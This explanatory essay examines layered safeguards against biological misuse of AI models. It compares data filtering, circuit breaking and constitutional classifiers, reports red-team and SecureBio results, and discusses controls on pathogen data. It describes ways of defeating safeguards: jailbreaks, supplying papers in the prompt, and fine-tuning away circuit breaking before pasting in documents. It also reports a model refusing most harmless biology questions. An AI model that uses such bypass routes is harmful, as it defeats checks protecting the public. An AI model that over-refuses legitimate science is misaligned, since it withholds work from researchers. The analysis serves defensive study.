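The best-known picture of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason, who argued in the medical journal *BMJ* that blaming individuals isolates errors from the system in which they happen (Reason, 2000). He compared the system's protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a patient is harmed only when the holes line up. For example, a doctor might prescribe ten times the right dose on a day when the pharmacist is too busy to check it and the nurse has never given the drug before. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum,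 who remembered a conference where six speakers in a row showed diagrams of the cheese.

The same article points out that Reason's model emphasizes chance over deliberate action, so its holes open and close at random. Attackers, however, look for holes. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting through every layer, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers therefore protect much better when defenders limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an account after a few suspicious requests.

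### How much a second layer adds

Suppose that a filter and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the result depends on their correlation, which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the layers always fail together. If p is the chance that each layer fails and ρ is the correlation, the chance that both fail is

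p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second layer that stops 90% of attacks when tested alone may thus stop fewer than half of the attacks that get past the first. A cruder layer that stops only 70% of attacks would help more if its failures were independent of the first layer's, because only 3% of attacks would then get past both.

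Two safeguards can fail together even if they have no technical flaw in common, because some attackers are more capable than others. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 attackers are casual and 10 are determined. The filter and the classifier each miss 3% of the casual attackers and 73% of the determined ones, which is still 10% overall. Even if nothing else connects the two layers' failures, about 5.4% of attackers get past both layers, nearly all of them determined, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 between the failures. The pattern is plausible because someone who can select and prepare a set of virology papers is probably also better than average at getting past a classifier.

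Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared almost all their weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to the standard training process all three rely on. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

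Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It doesn't assess filtering, and most of the conditions concern misbehaving models rather than human attackers. Still, their argument gives developers a reason to filter, because filtering fails for a different reason than refusal training and circuit breaking do. A little fine-tuning can undo both of those, while a filter fails when somebody supplies the missing text.

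### Filtering and circuit breaking together

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether circuit breaking could cover the gaps in their filter. The method adds small sets of weights at six depths in the network. Training adjusts these weights so that the model's internal signals stay the same on harmless text but shift in an unrelated direction on hazardous text.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either defense alone. In the open-book test, filtered models could use an abstract in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking prevented this. Models with both defenses also withstood an attack that puts 16 solved questions in the prompt before the real one. Filtering alone had done worse against this attack than circuit breaking alone. Models with both defenses also better resisted direct changes to their internal signals, but adding circuit breaking improved resistance to hostile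 fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails | Holds about as well as filtering alone |
| Fine-tuning and hazardous text in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

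The last row shows a limit of Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which the holes in all the layers have to line up at the same moment. Someone with a copy of the weights can defeat the layers one at a time, by fine-tuning the model to remove circuit breaking permanently and then pasting in documents at any later time. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore make this combination look much safer than it is.

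The attack may also require no hazardous training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored suppressed knowledge, and if it also restores the ability to use supplied text, the attacker needs only those articles and the papers relevant to the question.

### If monitoring works, why filter?

Critics can argue that a model's other safeguards make filtering redundant. Even a perfectly filtered model can find hazardous papers on the internet, so its developer needs refusals or monitoring good enough to stop it from using them. Safeguards that good would also stop an unfiltered model from answering from memory, so filtering would seem to have drawbacks without adding protection.

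O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to reduce the number of successful attacks but not to prevent them all, so they suggest filtering closed models as well. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and a filter would stop half of those. The share of attacks that succeed would then fall from 5% to 2.5%. If the people who get past the classifier mostly supply the relevant papers themselves, the filter might stop only a tenth of their attacks, and the share would fall only to 4.5%. Filtering would be redundant only if monitoring never failed, but its benefit may be small.

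Filtering helps most when a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, succeeds briefly. With an unfiltered model, a single success can give the attacker whatever the model knows about the question. An attacker using a filtered model also has to find the right documents and get them past the classifier, which gives the developer more chances to notice. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. A model weakened this way may also be worse at understanding unfamiliar papers, though nobody appears to have tested this on a filtered model.

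Filtering also helps if somebody steals a model's weights, as Jerry Wei acknowledged, because the developer's classifiers and account monitoring stay behind on its servers. It would probably be only a small obstacle to the thieves, since a group that can break into a leading AI company can probably pay to train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering would matter more if they posted the weights online, where many people with less money and skill could download them.

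Filtering training data can also limit the damage when someone weakens another safeguard by mistake. Developers adjust refusals and classifiers after a model's release, and an adjustment can let through requests that the model used to refuse. Such an adjustment does not restore the knowledge that filtering kept out of the model's weights.

The developer has to weigh these benefits against the useful biology that a broad filter removes and the expense of retraining after a mistake. Relaxing other safeguards also reduces the benefit, as the break-even formula shows. The developer of a closed model with strong monitoring could reasonably conclude that the same money would do more good spent on better classifiers.

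### How well the alternative holds up

Anthropic came to roughly that conclusion. Wei said that classifiers gave strong protection, and that the company could adapt them to other threats and update them against new attacks more easily. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to block. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

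Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system that uses only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation required. A linear probe on the model's internal signals monitors all conversations and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate language model for further checking. The system then combines the two scores.

The probe has different weaknesses from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, its errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and used less compute. All three were trained on much the same examples, so the advantage probably came from the probe using the protected model's internal state instead of the text.

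To test the systems, the company paid people to look for a single attack that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Serious attacks per million attempts |
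|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that checks each answer alongside the question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight questions, despite about 1,700 hours of trying. That is impressive, but testers found only one serious attack, which is too few to show how much the system improved. If it were no better than the previous generation, they should have found about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the pair of classifiers in the third row, that chance would be close to 50%. Failing to find an attack that works on all eight questions also doesn't show that none exists. Paid testers found none against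 that pair, but experts outside the program later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Outside testers have also found both progress and remaining gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that its testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried, using techniques that worked across many kinds of harmful request. But the time they took to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours and adds that protection still varies between companies. Several hours would deter a casual attacker but perhaps not a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

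SecureBio, an organization that tests how models handle requests about biology, has published more recent measurements. Its 542 prompts, written by specialists, cover some subjects that a model should refuse to discuss with the general public and others that are harmless or borderline. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts in October and early November, while the refusal rate of Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced the fall to changes in how often the company's screening outside the model blocked a request. These tests don't measure resistance to a skilled attacker, but they show that a safeguard can weaken after release without any change to the model.

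SecureBio's results also suggest that classifiers can make models less useful to scientists, which is Anthropic's complaint about filtering. On October 29, Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline questions. In an earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues had found that their system would block only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The two figures are compatible because most users never ask about viruses, but a biologist would notice the refusals. However, a developer can correct classifiers quickly. By November 5, Opus 5.5 was answering 56.7% of the same questions and still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. If a developer had filtered too much biology out of a model, it would have to train the missing material back in.

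Monitoring can also reveal who is trying to misuse a model. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). A filter might have made the models less useful to them, but it would not have revealed that they were trying. However, the number of attempts that monitoring catches doesn't show how many it misses.

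Anthropic has good reason to prefer classifiers for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic's own tests and AISI's suggest that the classifiers have become much harder to break, and the company can repair them without training a new model. Filtering may still add protection, but nobody has published a comparison of the same classifiers on filtered and unfiltered versions of a leading model.

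### When the outer layers are gone

Safeguards other than filtering help little once a developer publishes the weights. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five current safeguards: filtering, training methods applied after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. Monitoring and access control do not extend to downloaded copies, and users can undo the later training by fine-tuning. Test results may lead a developer not to publish, but they have no effect on what people do with copies they already have. Filtering is then the only safeguard that still takes real effort to overcome. Casper and colleagues recommend research on releasing models in stages, with partial access first, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before they give up control.

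### Making the missing data harder to get

Governments could add a layer that still works after a model is openly released by restricting the data an attacker needs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes such a system for new data about dangerous viruses. The system would sort biological data into five tiers and leave the lowest, which covers the vast majority of the data, unrestricted.

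| Tier | What the data could teach an AI model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
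| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest technical controls |

In the top two tiers, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too.

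This would make withheld data more like a key, because the owners could withdraw one person's access. It would also reduce the need for filtering, because data that never reaches the web can't end up in a developer's training collection by accident. Even developers who don't filter would be unlikely to train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the data needed for hostile fine-tuning would make it safer to publish model weights.

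The proposal covers only data that scientists have yet to produce, which leaves a large gap. The viral sequences that Maiwald and his colleagues used to undo their filter are already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The controls would be most useful for new laboratory measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in its behavior, which are expensive to produce and hard for an attacker to replace.

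Bloomfield and colleagues assume that those measurements are what make a model dangerous, and acknowledge that this needs testing. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, much of the relevant data is already beyond the reach of the controls. The proposal also does little about ordinary language models, which learn about viruses from books and papers. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios that she was concerned about specialized biological models, not the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

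The controls would also slow some useful research. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, and scientists already complain of waiting months for permission to use human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak and fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories could comply.

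The rules would apply to both privately funded and government-funded scientists, but only in countries that adopted them. Bloomfield and colleagues say the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories has similar rules. Otherwise, a laboratory elsewhere could post the same kind of measurements online, and anyone with a filtered model could download them.
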